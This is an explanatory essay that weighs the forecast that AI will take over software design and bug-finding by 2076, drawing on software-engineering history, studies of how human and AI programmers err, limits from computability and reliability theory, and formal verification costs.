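# Whether AI will take over software design and error-catching from human programmers within fifty years

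## What the forecast claims and what would make it true

Software engineering is the work of specifying, designing, writing, checking and maintaining computer programs. People have always done most of it, using increasingly powerful tools, and since 2025 those tools have included AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks with little help. A bolder forecast is that by the end of 2076, machines will be better than people at designing software and workflows and at finding errors in programs, and will have taken over this work. These are the parts of the job that depend most on judgement.

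People have complained since at least 1968, when attendees at a NATO conference in Germany coined the phrase "software crisis", that programs come late, work badly and contain too many faults. Supporters of the forecast attribute these problems to a weakness of human minds that machines need not share.

"Take over" is ambiguous. A machine may be able to do a job that nobody gives it, and a person may still sign off on work that a machine did from start to finish. People often cite evidence for one of these as if it settled the other.

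### How a program comes about

Take a clinic with four doctors whose patients book by telephone. The manager wants online booking.

Someone first has to write a *specification*, a statement of what the program should do that anyone can later use to judge it. A specification for a doctors' office booking program might say that patients can book any free slot with their own doctor, that no two patients get the same slot, and that patients can cancel up to a day ahead. This is ambiguous, because "a day ahead" could mean 24 hours or any time on the previous date. It is also incomplete, because the manager forgot to mention that the receptionist holds back two slots every morning for urgent cases. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a professional body's summary of accepted practice, names ambiguity and incompleteness as the two main problems with requirements in real projects.

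Next the programmers divide the system into parts (a calendar that stores the slots, a web page for patients, a program that sends reminders) and decide how the parts work together. For example, they choose which part determines who gets the slot when two patients click on 9:30 at the same moment. *Software design* means deciding what a program should do, how to divide it and how the parts work together, as distinct from writing the code. *Workflow design* is the related task of deciding the sequence of steps that people, programs or AI agents follow to get something done, such as whether the program texts the next person on the waiting list or the receptionist phones them when a patient cancels.

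Coding comes next. Suppose the code checks whether 9:30 is free and records the booking a fraction of a second later. If another patient's request arrives in between, both patients get the slot. This is a *bug*, a fault that makes a program behave differently from how its makers intended. Suppose also that each appointment's web address ends in a number, and anyone who changes the number can see a stranger's appointment. This bug is also a *vulnerability*, because an attacker can exploit it.

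Testing means running the program on prepared cases. A test with one patient at a time will pass without exposing the double booking. The programmer then proposes the change in a *pull request*, and a colleague checks it before accepting it, which is called *code review*. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, a pull request's page shows the discussion, the changed lines, automated test results and any missing approvals, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. A careful reviewer might spot the gap between looking up and recording. The clinic then releases the program, and when the clocks go back in late October, reminders start arriving an hour out. Somebody has to find the fault, fix it and put the fix through testing and review.

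*Design* here means specifying the software and dividing it into parts. *Error-catching* means finding faults by reading, testing, analysis or proof, and it includes code review and tracing faults after release. Coding is neither, but the most quoted figures about AI and software measure it.

Mistakes near the start of the chain tend to cost the most. Each requirement leads to many design decisions, the IEEE Computer Society points out, and each design decision to many decisions about code, with tests to match, so a requirement that someone missed can force rework all the way down. The guide also describes a bug as a gap between what software does and what people intend it to do, and this has a consequence for error-catching. Nobody, human or machine, can find every bug by studying the code. The clinic's program offers all the morning slots to the public, exactly as the specification demands.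 It would even pass *formal verification*, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The fault is visible only to someone who knows about the urgent cases. (A machine could of course ask the receptionist. Whether it would think to ask is a question about design ability.)

For now, these machines are mostly *language models*, systems trained on very large amounts of text that can write prose and program code on request. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps with little human help. The clinic's manager could describe the booking system to one in a paragraph and get back a working program, but it would still lack whatever the paragraph left out.

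### Three senses of taking over

One sense is *technical feasibility*, meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone asks them to. A contest in 2076 could test this. The best machine systems and the best human teams would get the same few hundred commissions, including some with no precedent. Customers would judge the designs without knowing who made them, and both sides would look for planted bugs. The organizers would then wait a few years for unplanned bugs to surface and add up the costs. Machines would confirm the forecast by winning across the whole range. It would be refuted if human teams still did better for similar money on a substantial class of design problems or bugs. Even if machines beat people, people working with machines might beat machines alone. The forecast would still be strictly true, since it compares machines with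 people, but this is probably not what most people picture when they hear "taken over".

*Actual use* means that machines do most of the work. Counting hours would understate the share done by fast machines, and counting lines of code would miss design, which produces few lines. A better method would be to sample programs released in 2076 and trace whether a person or a machine made each major design decision and found each fault. A clear machine majority in both would confirm the forecast, and a clear human majority in either would refute that half of it. Employment figures would be weaker evidence, because if the world wanted ten times as much software as now, machines could do nine tenths of the work while as many people as today did the rest.

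In the most demanding sense, the forecast claims that AI will have *final authority*, meaning that no person decides what to build or approves its release. A manager who asks for a booking system and later approves its release still holds final authority, however little they understood of the work in between. An observer in 2076 would check release rules and logs to see whether a named person can stop a release and whether anyone ever does. The forecast would be true in this sense if machines routinely commissioned and released software with no such person involved, and false if laws or company rules still required a human decision and people really made it. If someone has authority on paper but approves three hundred changes a day and has refused none in years, it seems more honest to record both facts than to call the forecast true or false.

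In the clinic example, the forecast could be true in some of these senses and false in others. Suppose that in 2076 an AI agent interviews the manager and the receptionist, learns about the urgent slots, and writes the specification and the design, after which other agents code, test and review. The manager reads a one-page summary and approves it, because the health regulator requires a person's name on the form. If that is typical, the forecast is true of technical feasibility and actual use but false of final authority. If most clinics instead keep their old systems, which work well enough and are maintained by local programmers, machines could be far better at the work and still do only a minority of it.

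Conversely, proof that machines had taken over software design in practice would not show that they had become better at it than people. A clinic with little money might choose an agent's system over a better one from a good human team because it costs a hundredth as much, then release it unread because nobody on the staff could judge it. The agent would have the work and, in practice, the authority, but its only advantage would be price.

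*Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) describes automation that starts with tasks like coding and code review and moves on to more abstract work, until a "software engine" made of many agents turns customers' requirements into finished programs. People would then engineer the engine and design its workflow, while machines designed the software. The forecast covers both kinds of design, so it would be half wrong. But this division may not last, because machines already do small pieces of workflow design. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which came out in October 2026, decides which AI model should handle each step of a coding task, and the company's Copilot automations can propose changes to themselves for developers to approve, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe*.

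The definition of software engineering could also change before the forecast is judged. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (2026), the write-up of a keynote by Robert Feldt, counts prompts, policies and organisational routines among the things that software engineers build, because models and people act on them while a system runs. It concludes that the field will grow. If it does, a sceptic in 2076 could always point to some new human task at the edge of the field and declare the forecast false. It is fairer to keep the definitions fixed and judge the forecast by who does the designing and error-catching, whatever else people called software engineers do by then.

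As of December 2026, AI has a larger role in drafting code than in giving it final approval. More than 40 per cent of the pull requests on GitHub in September began as an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March, but they still had to go through the same review process as any other change, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, an account of GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and engineers approve it, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. These figures measure who drafts code, not who designs the software.

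### The argument and the evidence it needs

Set out in steps, the case for the forecast is this:

1. Today's software has poor designs and many faults because human minds are limited.
2. Machines lack those limits, or can exceed them.
3. Machines can do the work at scale and at an acceptable cost.
4. People will let them do it.

If all four claims are true by 2076, machines will take over software design and error-catching. The takeover is technically feasible if just the claims about ability and cost are true. For machines to actually be used this way, people must also consent, and whether machines get final authority depends almost entirely on that consent.

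The premise about human limits supports the conclusion less than its place at the top of the list suggests. Machines could overtake human programmers even if most faults had some other cause, but the promise of better software would be weaker. Three of the clinic's four faults show why. The double booking plausibly came from the limits of human attention, and a machine that never tires would prevent it. The urgent slots were missing because of something one person never told another. The reminders may have gone wrong because the manager insisted on opening in September, which left no time to test the clock change. A machine would prevent these last two faults only if it asked better questions than people do, or worked so fast that the deadline stopped mattering. The relevant evidence includes studies of where faults originate and inquiries into failed projects.

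A machine without human limits may still have limits of its own, so the second premise holds only if machines' weaknesses do less damage than human ones. Some mathematical theorems are relevant because they restrict every possible checker of programs. Tests of AI systems are also relevant, including measurements of their *time horizon* (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a stated probability), and so are direct comparisons of machines and people on design problems and real bugs.

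The evidence on scale and cost comes from experiments with working programmers and from company records. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and used those differences in timing to estimate the tools' effects. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to output or employment. With agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents' pull requests may be more work to check, since Rojas notes that 87 per cent of them alter more than one file, against 79 per cent of other pull requests. This counts against the third premise for as long as people do the checking. If machines became trustworthy reviewers, the bottleneck might well disappear, so the case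 for scale depends heavily on the error-catching half of the forecast.

The forecast also depends on whether people would let AI take over this work. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they should, because coding agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people can. But it keeps human oversight of architecture decisions with long-lived consequences, security-critical parts of regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. These exceptions cover much of software design. Developers in 2026 were more cautious still. They used agents widely to write and test code but relied on manual checks to decide what reached production, as Daws (2026) reported in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), based on two roundtables of academic and industrial experts, predicts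 that machines will write more and more of the specifications and people will judge whether those specifications capture what somebody wanted. Its purpose was to say what future engineers should learn, so it largely assumes that the profession will survive. Better evidence on whether people will consent will come from law, liability rules, and what companies do once checking becomes the expensive part of software development.

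Because the forecast covers fifty years, a task that machines already do better than people in 2026 is good evidence for it, while a task they fail at is only weak evidence against it. Machines are unlikely to lose an ability they already have, and they have until 2076 to gain others. An obstacle counts heavily against the forecast only if better machines would not remove it, as with a theorem, a fact about the clinic that nobody gives the machine, or a law that people want to keep.

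## Whether human limits are the cause of bad software

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made the classic argument from human limits in *The Humble Programmer* (1972), his lecture accepting the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He said that a competent programmer is "fully aware of the strictly limited size of his own skull", and he used those limits to explain the software crisis. Computers had become more than a thousand times as powerful, and society's ambitions for them had grown in proportion, but programmers had the same brains as before.

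A program's behaviour depends on combinations of circumstances, and the number of combinations grows fast. In the clinic's booking system, ten yes-or-no facts about a booking (such as whether the receptionist is holding the slot back, whether the patient belongs to this doctor, or whether someone else has just clicked on it) make 1,024 cases. Thirty such facts make more than a billion. Nobody can think through a billion cases, so programmers use abstraction, which means treating a whole class of cases as one and reasoning about the class. This works until one of the cases differs in a way that matters. The programmer then writes a bug and will have trouble catching it later, because they check the code with the same simplified picture that left the case out. Testing is only a limited help because, as Dijkstra pointed out, it can show that a program has bugs but not that it has none, and a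 few thousand tests cover very little of a billion cases.

Both memory and habit limit programmers. Dijkstra once gave experienced volunteers a small programming exercise, and none of them found the simplest solution. Because they were used to loops that increment a counter, they could not see a loop without one.

His remedy was for programmers to write only programs that a mind can manage, and to work out a proof of correctness as they wrote them. He thought this could make large systems almost free of bugs before the end of the 1970s, with a few per cent of the labour they then required. That didn't happen, but he may still be right that human limits cause bad software.

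Dijkstra also warned that better tools would not make programming easy, because programmers would use them to attack problems that had been out of reach. The same may well be true of better minds. If faults come from the gap between what people attempt and what they can manage, people could give a machine with ten times the capacity problems ten times as hard, and it could make as many faults as they do now. It would still do better than people on any given problem, but software overall might not become more reliable.

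### Which difficulties a better mind would remove

*No Silver Bullet* (Frederick Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into two kinds. *Essential* complexity belongs to the problem. Any correct program for the clinic has to deal with its four doctors, urgent cases and cancellation rule. *Accidental* complexity comes from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had removed accidental complexity and that too little of it was left for another advance of that size. If a fraction *a* of all effort is accidental, removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). If half the effort is accidental, productivity doubles. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was close to that.

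This calculation applies only to tools that help people express a design they already have. Brooks wrote that the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it", and a machine that produces the design is working on that essential part. He expected little from the AI of his day, but he also recommended finding and training great designers, which would be pointless if a better mind were no help with essential complexity.

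How much greater capacity would help depends on where the complexity comes from. Some of it comes from the number of parts that affect one another, and more capacity clearly helps with that. Software also has no natural shape, so people cannot picture it as an architect pictures a floor plan. This would presumably be little handicap to a machine that never relied on pictures. Other complexity comes from outside. The clinic's program has to accept the insurer's forms and the laboratory's date format, which are the way they are because different people designed them, and redesigning the program alone cannot simplify them. A machine could learn a thousand arbitrary formats faster than a person, but it would still have to conform to all of them. Laws and users' wishes also keep changing after release.

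Brooks thought that clients do not know what they want, and that they cannot specify a modern system correctly until they have tried some versions of it. Speed may matter more than intelligence here. If a machine can build a version in an hour, the clinic's manager can try twenty before choosing one, but the manager still has to try them and notice what is wrong.

### Where the errors come from

Jon Bentley's experience suggests that bugs do not arise only because programs grow too large for the mind to grasp. In *Programming Pearls*, a 1986 book of essays, he described asking professional programmers to write a binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. The program takes about a dozen lines. They had a couple of hours, and about nine in ten found bugs in their own code. This was a classroom exercise rather than a controlled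 experiment, but it is hard to see how a dozen lines could exceed anyone's capacity. Programs like this tend to fail in edge cases, such as an empty list or a missing entry. Such mistakes still reflect a human limit, but it is a limit of care, which should be among the easiest for a tireless machine to escape.

The findings differ for larger systems. In a 1975 study of the errors IBM found while testing its DOS/VS operating system, Albert Endres attributed almost half to trouble understanding the problem, communicating it or knowing how to solve it. A more detailed study, Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), examined 87 safety-related errors in the Voyager probes' software and 122 in Galileo's, all found during late testing. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness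 in the project had made that mistake likely.

About half the faults (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo) were functions that existed but did not do what the requirements demanded. Others were missing operations, wrong limits and mismatches with other parts of the spacecraft. Apart from the mismatches, the main human mistake was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of the safety-related cases of this kind, nobody had written the requirement down. The mismatches came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. Programmers lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved.

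Lutz's sample probably makes requirements look somewhat worse than they are, because it contains only errors that survived until engineers put the parts together, and earlier tests would have caught many simple slips. She also found that errors unrelated to safety more often began in the design phase. Even so, a programmer with perfect memory and concentration would have made many of the same mistakes, because the missing information was known only to someone else or to nobody. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that engineers keep discovering requirements for spacecraft and similar systems after deployment, which more interviews at the start would not have revealed.

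The most direct evidence for a weakness that human minds share comes from an experiment on redundant software. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by majority vote. This works well if the programs fail on different occasions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

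The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. To see whether the failures were independent, suppose that version *i* fails on a fraction *p*ᵢ of the tests. With independent failures, the chance that every version passes a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the 27 versions fail independently, the chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all 27, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and pᵢ is the chance that version i fails. The chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. For these programs, that is about 127 tests in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed at once.

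About half of the 45 faults in the programs appeared in more than one version, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the answers differed in borderline cases. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for one arrangement of the points and forgot the other. Even the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer contained several shared faults.

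Unclear instructions are an unlikely cause of the shared failures, because researchers had already corrected the specification in an earlier experiment. Knight and Leveson left open two explanations, that human minds may share certain misconceptions or that some parts of the problem may be hard for any programmer. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model of the shared failures that minor changes in working conditions would probably not help much in either case. Testing programmers that aren't human would separate the two explanations. A 2026 experiment did this with machines, but they had learned from people, which complicates the comparison.

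### Money, conflicting wishes and organisations

Some people think that bad software has little to do with the limits of the human mind. In *Why software has bugs*, an undated essay on naml.us, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving argues that people could write software without bugs but that most buyers would not find it worth the price. His main example is the modern processor, which has around a billion transistors and usually works correctly because its makers spend vast sums on formal verification. He expects programmers to supply correct software when buyers want it enough to pay for it.

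Irving offers no figures, and his examples somewhat overstate how reliable the products are. Chipmakers publish lists of known errors in their processors, and carmakers, whose software he also praises, recall cars over bugs. Dijkstra held that reliable software would be cheaper, since programmers who avoid bugs need not spend time removing them. Both could be right about different bugs, because avoiding the first hundred saves money, but finding the last one may cost more than it is worth to a clinic, though not to a company that makes pacemakers.

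Correctness is expensive largely because it takes a lot of scarce human attention, so the economic explanation and the argument from human limits conflict less than they appear to. If a machine could do the same checking for a hundredth of the price, Irving's reasoning implies that software would have fewer bugs, unless buyers used the savings to get more features or an earlier release. The clinic's manager, for example, might well ask a faster programmer for an opening date before September.

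A machine would help less where people want incompatible things. Suppose the doctors want no empty slots, the receptionist wants two empty slots every morning and the patients want to cancel an hour beforehand. A machine could detect the conflict before anyone wrote code and estimate how each compromise would affect each group, which would be better than many projects manage. But more intelligence does not settle whose wishes should take priority. If the manager makes a bad choice, even perfectly written software will implement that choice.

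The way an organisation communicates also affects the programs it builds. Melvin Conway, in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), argued that the design of a system copies the lines of communication in the organisation that builds it, which is now known as Conway's law. People who build connected parts of a program have to agree on how those parts will work together, so how well the parts fit depends on how well those people communicate. If three teams build the clinic's system, it will probably have three main parts, whether or not three is a sensible number. The mismatches Lutz found between teams are what we would expect if Conway was right. She advised dividing up responsibility for the parts of a project but not communication about the whole.

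If one machine built the whole system, no teams would need to communicate with each other. The boundaries with the insurer and the laboratory would remain, because those organisations own their systems. Boundaries could also return inside the project if the work were split among many agents that each saw only part of it, an approach that currently gets the best results from agents on one kind of task.

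### Whether language models escape these limits

A language model's closest equivalent to skull size is its *context*, the text it can take into account at once. Developers measure it in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Context has grown quickly. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) used programming models that could take in about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents batches of source files with a budget of 60,000 tokens, plus background material.

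Taking text in is not the same as paying attention to it. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The projects averaged 57,000 lines of code. Agents that had to audit a whole project at once found fewer than 1 per cent of these bugs. When the researchers divided each project into small sets of files and started a separate session for each, the agents found roughly ten times as many. The best result, from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, was 20.8 per cent. (The agents also reported thousands of other faults, most of them real, so these percentages understate how much they can find.)

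This resembles Dijkstra's advice to stick to what the mind can manage, but the cause may be different. Agents auditing a whole project reported only a handful of findings, so they may have stopped early rather than lost track, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. Either way, the remedy was to run 740 sessions, which is far easier to arrange with machines than with people. Raising the reasoning effort of the cheaper model GPT-5.6 Luna from the lowest setting to the highest also increased the share of bugs found from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent, while the cost for all 20 projects rose from $8 to $131.

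Models could also inherit human faults, since they learn to program largely from code that people wrote, bugs included. Jesse and colleagues tested this on 16,899 bugs from Java projects, each confined to a single statement. They gave Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, the code just before each bug and let it continue. The largest version reproduced the historical bug 4,452 times and the later correction 2,267 times. The rest matched neither and were mostly wrong in some other way. The bugs it reproduced had also taken people longer to fix, with a median of 265 recorded changes to the project before the correction, against 106 where Codex wrote the correct version. Adding one explanatory comment to the code brought the counts almost level, at 5,329 bugs and 5,149 corrections.

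Code models also did worse when the surrounding code contained faults. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that a small CodeGen model's success rate fell by more than half when the code it had to continue contained a single potential bug.

Better models still had this problem. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of seven models on 546 Java bugs. The newest model, GPT-4o, reproduced the old bug exactly in 28 per cent of cases and the correction exactly in another 28 per cent. Of the 184 lines it wrote that were closer to the bug than to the correction, 152 (83 per cent) were exact copies of the bug, compared with 38 per cent for the older GPT-4. This looks more like memory than like the model making the same misjudgement as a human programmer, although the study found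 a similar pattern with more recent bugs, which were less likely to be in the models' training data.

These experiments are easy to overinterpret. The models were completing a file, with no specification of what the next line should achieve and no chance to run the result. In effect, they had to guess what the original programmer wrote next, which was a bug. A coding agent in 2026 has a stated task and can test its work. Guo and colleagues observed that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, performed well, but left them out of the main comparison because they were too slow for autocompletion. Developers can probably also reduce memorised bugs by cleaning the training data or rewarding models for code that works.

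A better test is to give agents a complete task that people have already done. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with five coding agents and 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some small open models. Each model wrote the program in three languages from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test of 200 cases, and 27 of those 48 then got all of a million further cases right, compared with six of the 27 students' programs. This comparison favours the agents, though. According to Shape of Code, later experiments with people had much lower error rates than the one in 1986, which suggests that using students had made human programmers look worse than they are.

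The agents' failures were not independent either. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The 21 programs that failed form 158 pairs from different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults points mainly to one geometric test, which decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

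Like the students, the non-human programmers made mistakes in the same places as one another, and those mistakes were in the geometry. Parts of the problem could be hard for anyone, or the models may have picked up a common misconception from human writing. The experiment cannot rule out either explanation. But some machines could already handle the geometry. Every program by OpenAI's Codex agent (by then a different product from the 2021 model of that name) that passed the entry test was right in all million cases.

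Where AI agents and people can be compared on ordinary code, their weaknesses overlap less than they would if agents had simply inherited human ones. *What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026) reports the results of running automatic code checkers on programs by people and by three AI models. In the Python code, over 56 per cent of the warnings about human work concerned interfaces, while all three models left very large numbers of function arguments unused. People drew more warnings in total than two of the models and fewer than the third. A warning is only a sign of possible trouble, so this is weak evidence about bugs. *PROBE* covers real bugs, though it measures which ones agents find, not which ones they write. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19 per cent of the agents' findings but 10 per cent of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a kind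 of input the code was supposed to accept made up 8 per cent of the findings and 18 per cent of the fixes. Different models found similar types of bug, which matters if one model is to check another's work.

These weaknesses may not last. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people working on the same projects. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. If one product has a weakness that another from the same year lacks, the weakness probably comes from how its makers built and trained that product, and so is unlikely to be permanent.

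## What mathematics allows any programmer, human or machine

Since the 1930s mathematicians have known of theorems that limit how well anyone can check programs. Better training may cure the weaknesses of particular AI products, but it cannot remove these limits. Human programmers face the same limits, although people sometimes cite the theorems as a reason why machines can never take over error-catching.

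### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, often because of a bug. It would be useful to have a checker that takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether the program will stop. This task is called the *halting problem*, and a proof that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no such checker can exist.

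Suppose somebody has written a program, H, that can always tell correctly whether a given program will stop on a given input. Another programmer can then use H as a component of a new program, D. Given the text of any program P, D uses H to find out whether P would stop if it ran on its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs for ever", D stops. H's answer is therefore wrong when D runs on its own text, so nobody can have written H.

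In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Rice extended this to almost everything else a tester might want to know. According to *Rice's theorem*, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what a program does rather than its text, such as the number of lines. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever gives two patients the same slot. If a perfect checker for double bookings existed, we could take any program P and write a new program that first runs P, sealed off so that it cannot book anything, and then, if P ever finishes, puts two patients into the 9:30 slot. The new program makes a double booking exactly when P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

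The theorems rule out a single procedure that always finishes, never makes a mistake and handles every program. A checker is possible if it gives up one of these requirements. It can return "don't know" for some programs, raise false alarms, or accept only programs in a restricted language where every loop runs a fixed number of times.

The theorems also don't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it found one. For more than 350 years, nobody could have said whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that it would not, and he didn't need a general method for solving the halting problem.

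Both theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits, so this method is impractical.

The theorems cover any procedure that someone could write down step by step, including a checklist that a person works through. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued, from a related theorem of Kurt Gödel's, that human mathematical insight is not a procedure. Even if they are right, people would have an advantage over every machine only if insight produced correct answers where procedures fail. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to arrive at Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is some reason to doubt that it would.

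So these theorems cannot settle whether human or machine programmers are better. Machines could find 95 per cent of bugs in 2076 and people 60 per cent without contradicting Rice's theorem. The theorems refute only the stronger claim that machines will one day find every bug in every program.

### How long a test would have to run

Tests cannot show that a program has no bugs, as Dijkstra pointed out, but they might show that it rarely fails. For systems such as aircraft controls, engineers have asked for less than one failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argued that no practical amount of testing can establish a failure rate that low.

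Suppose that a program fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = (ln 20)/λ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

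Testing one copy of the program for three billion hours would take about 340,000 years, and a single failure would make the test longer. Butler and Finelli's example is ten times stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. With one copy running, the average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours of testing needed. Three billion hours takes 34 years with 10,000 copies and about four months with a million. Butler and Finelli thought this approach hopeless partly because the systems they had in mind were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Cheap computing has weakened that objection for programs that can run in simulation.

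But running a million copies is useful only if they receive different inputs, because identical programs given the same input fail in the same way. The inputs also have to resemble those the program would receive in real use. The clinic could simulate a billion hours of June without finding the bug that sends reminders an hour off when the clocks change. Something must also check whether each output is correct, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than producing the output. Once a programmer fixes a bug, the hours that the old version ran are no longer straightforward evidence about the new one.

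Engineers have tried to get round this by plotting how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extending the line. For one program from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the line reached the target. Finding the last of these would, by coincidence, also take about 340,000 years.

A majority vote among several separately written programs would make failures very rare if the programs failed independently. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on about three inputs in a million million. The missile experiments, with students and later with coding agents, showed that programs do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli added that even if they did, tests could not establish it at failure rates this low. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours,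 a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

The statistician Bev Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". A machine can run far more tests than a person, but it cannot draw a stronger conclusion from the same number of hours of testing. Stronger conclusions require looking inside the program.

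### How to prove a small function correct

Formal verification does this. Suppose that the clinic's program needs a function to find the first free slot in a day's list, where *i* is a position in the list and the first position is 0:

```
i = 0
while slot[i] is taken:
    i = i + 1
return i
```

The specification has two parts. The *precondition*, which must be true before the function runs, is that at least one slot is free. The *postcondition*, which must be true afterwards, is that slot *i* is free and every slot before it is taken.

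The proof depends on an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here, the invariant is that every slot before *i* is taken.

1. At the start *i* is 0. There are no slots before it, so the invariant is true.
2. Each round finds that slot *i* is taken and then moves *i* on by one. The slots before the new *i* are the earlier ones plus the one just found taken, so the invariant is still true.
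3. By the precondition, some slot is free. Call its position *k*. Since every slot before *i* is taken, *i* cannot have passed *k*. The loop therefore stays inside the list and stops after at most *k* rounds.
4. When the loop stops, slot *i* is free and every slot before it is taken, which is the postcondition.

Step 3 solves the halting problem for this one program. The proof covers every possible list, which no set of tests could do. It also exposes a condition that a programmer might forget. On a fully booked day, the loop would run off the end of the list, so whoever uses the function must first prove that a slot is free.

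*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of verified programs, gives the same ingredients for a similar search function in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps, and the programmer adds hints that have no effect when the program runs. In Lean, the programmer builds the proof from named steps.

The last ingredient is the *checker*, a program that compares every step of a proof with fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The checker only has to follow a proof, not find one, so it can be short and does not conflict with Rice's theorem. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, recommends a checker of a few thousand lines in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), with independent versions to cross-check it. A language model that is wrong nine times out of ten can still produce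 a trustworthy proof, because the checker rejects the nine failures.

### What seL4 cost

The best-known measure of how much human effort formal verification takes is seL4, an operating system *kernel*. A kernel has full control of the machine, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the computer. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4's code follows its specification in every possible situation.

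The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that specifying, designing, writing and testing it took about two and a half person-years. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, leaving 11 for the kernel's proof. Since the proof covers about 7,500 lines of the kernel, each person verified roughly three lines of code per working day.

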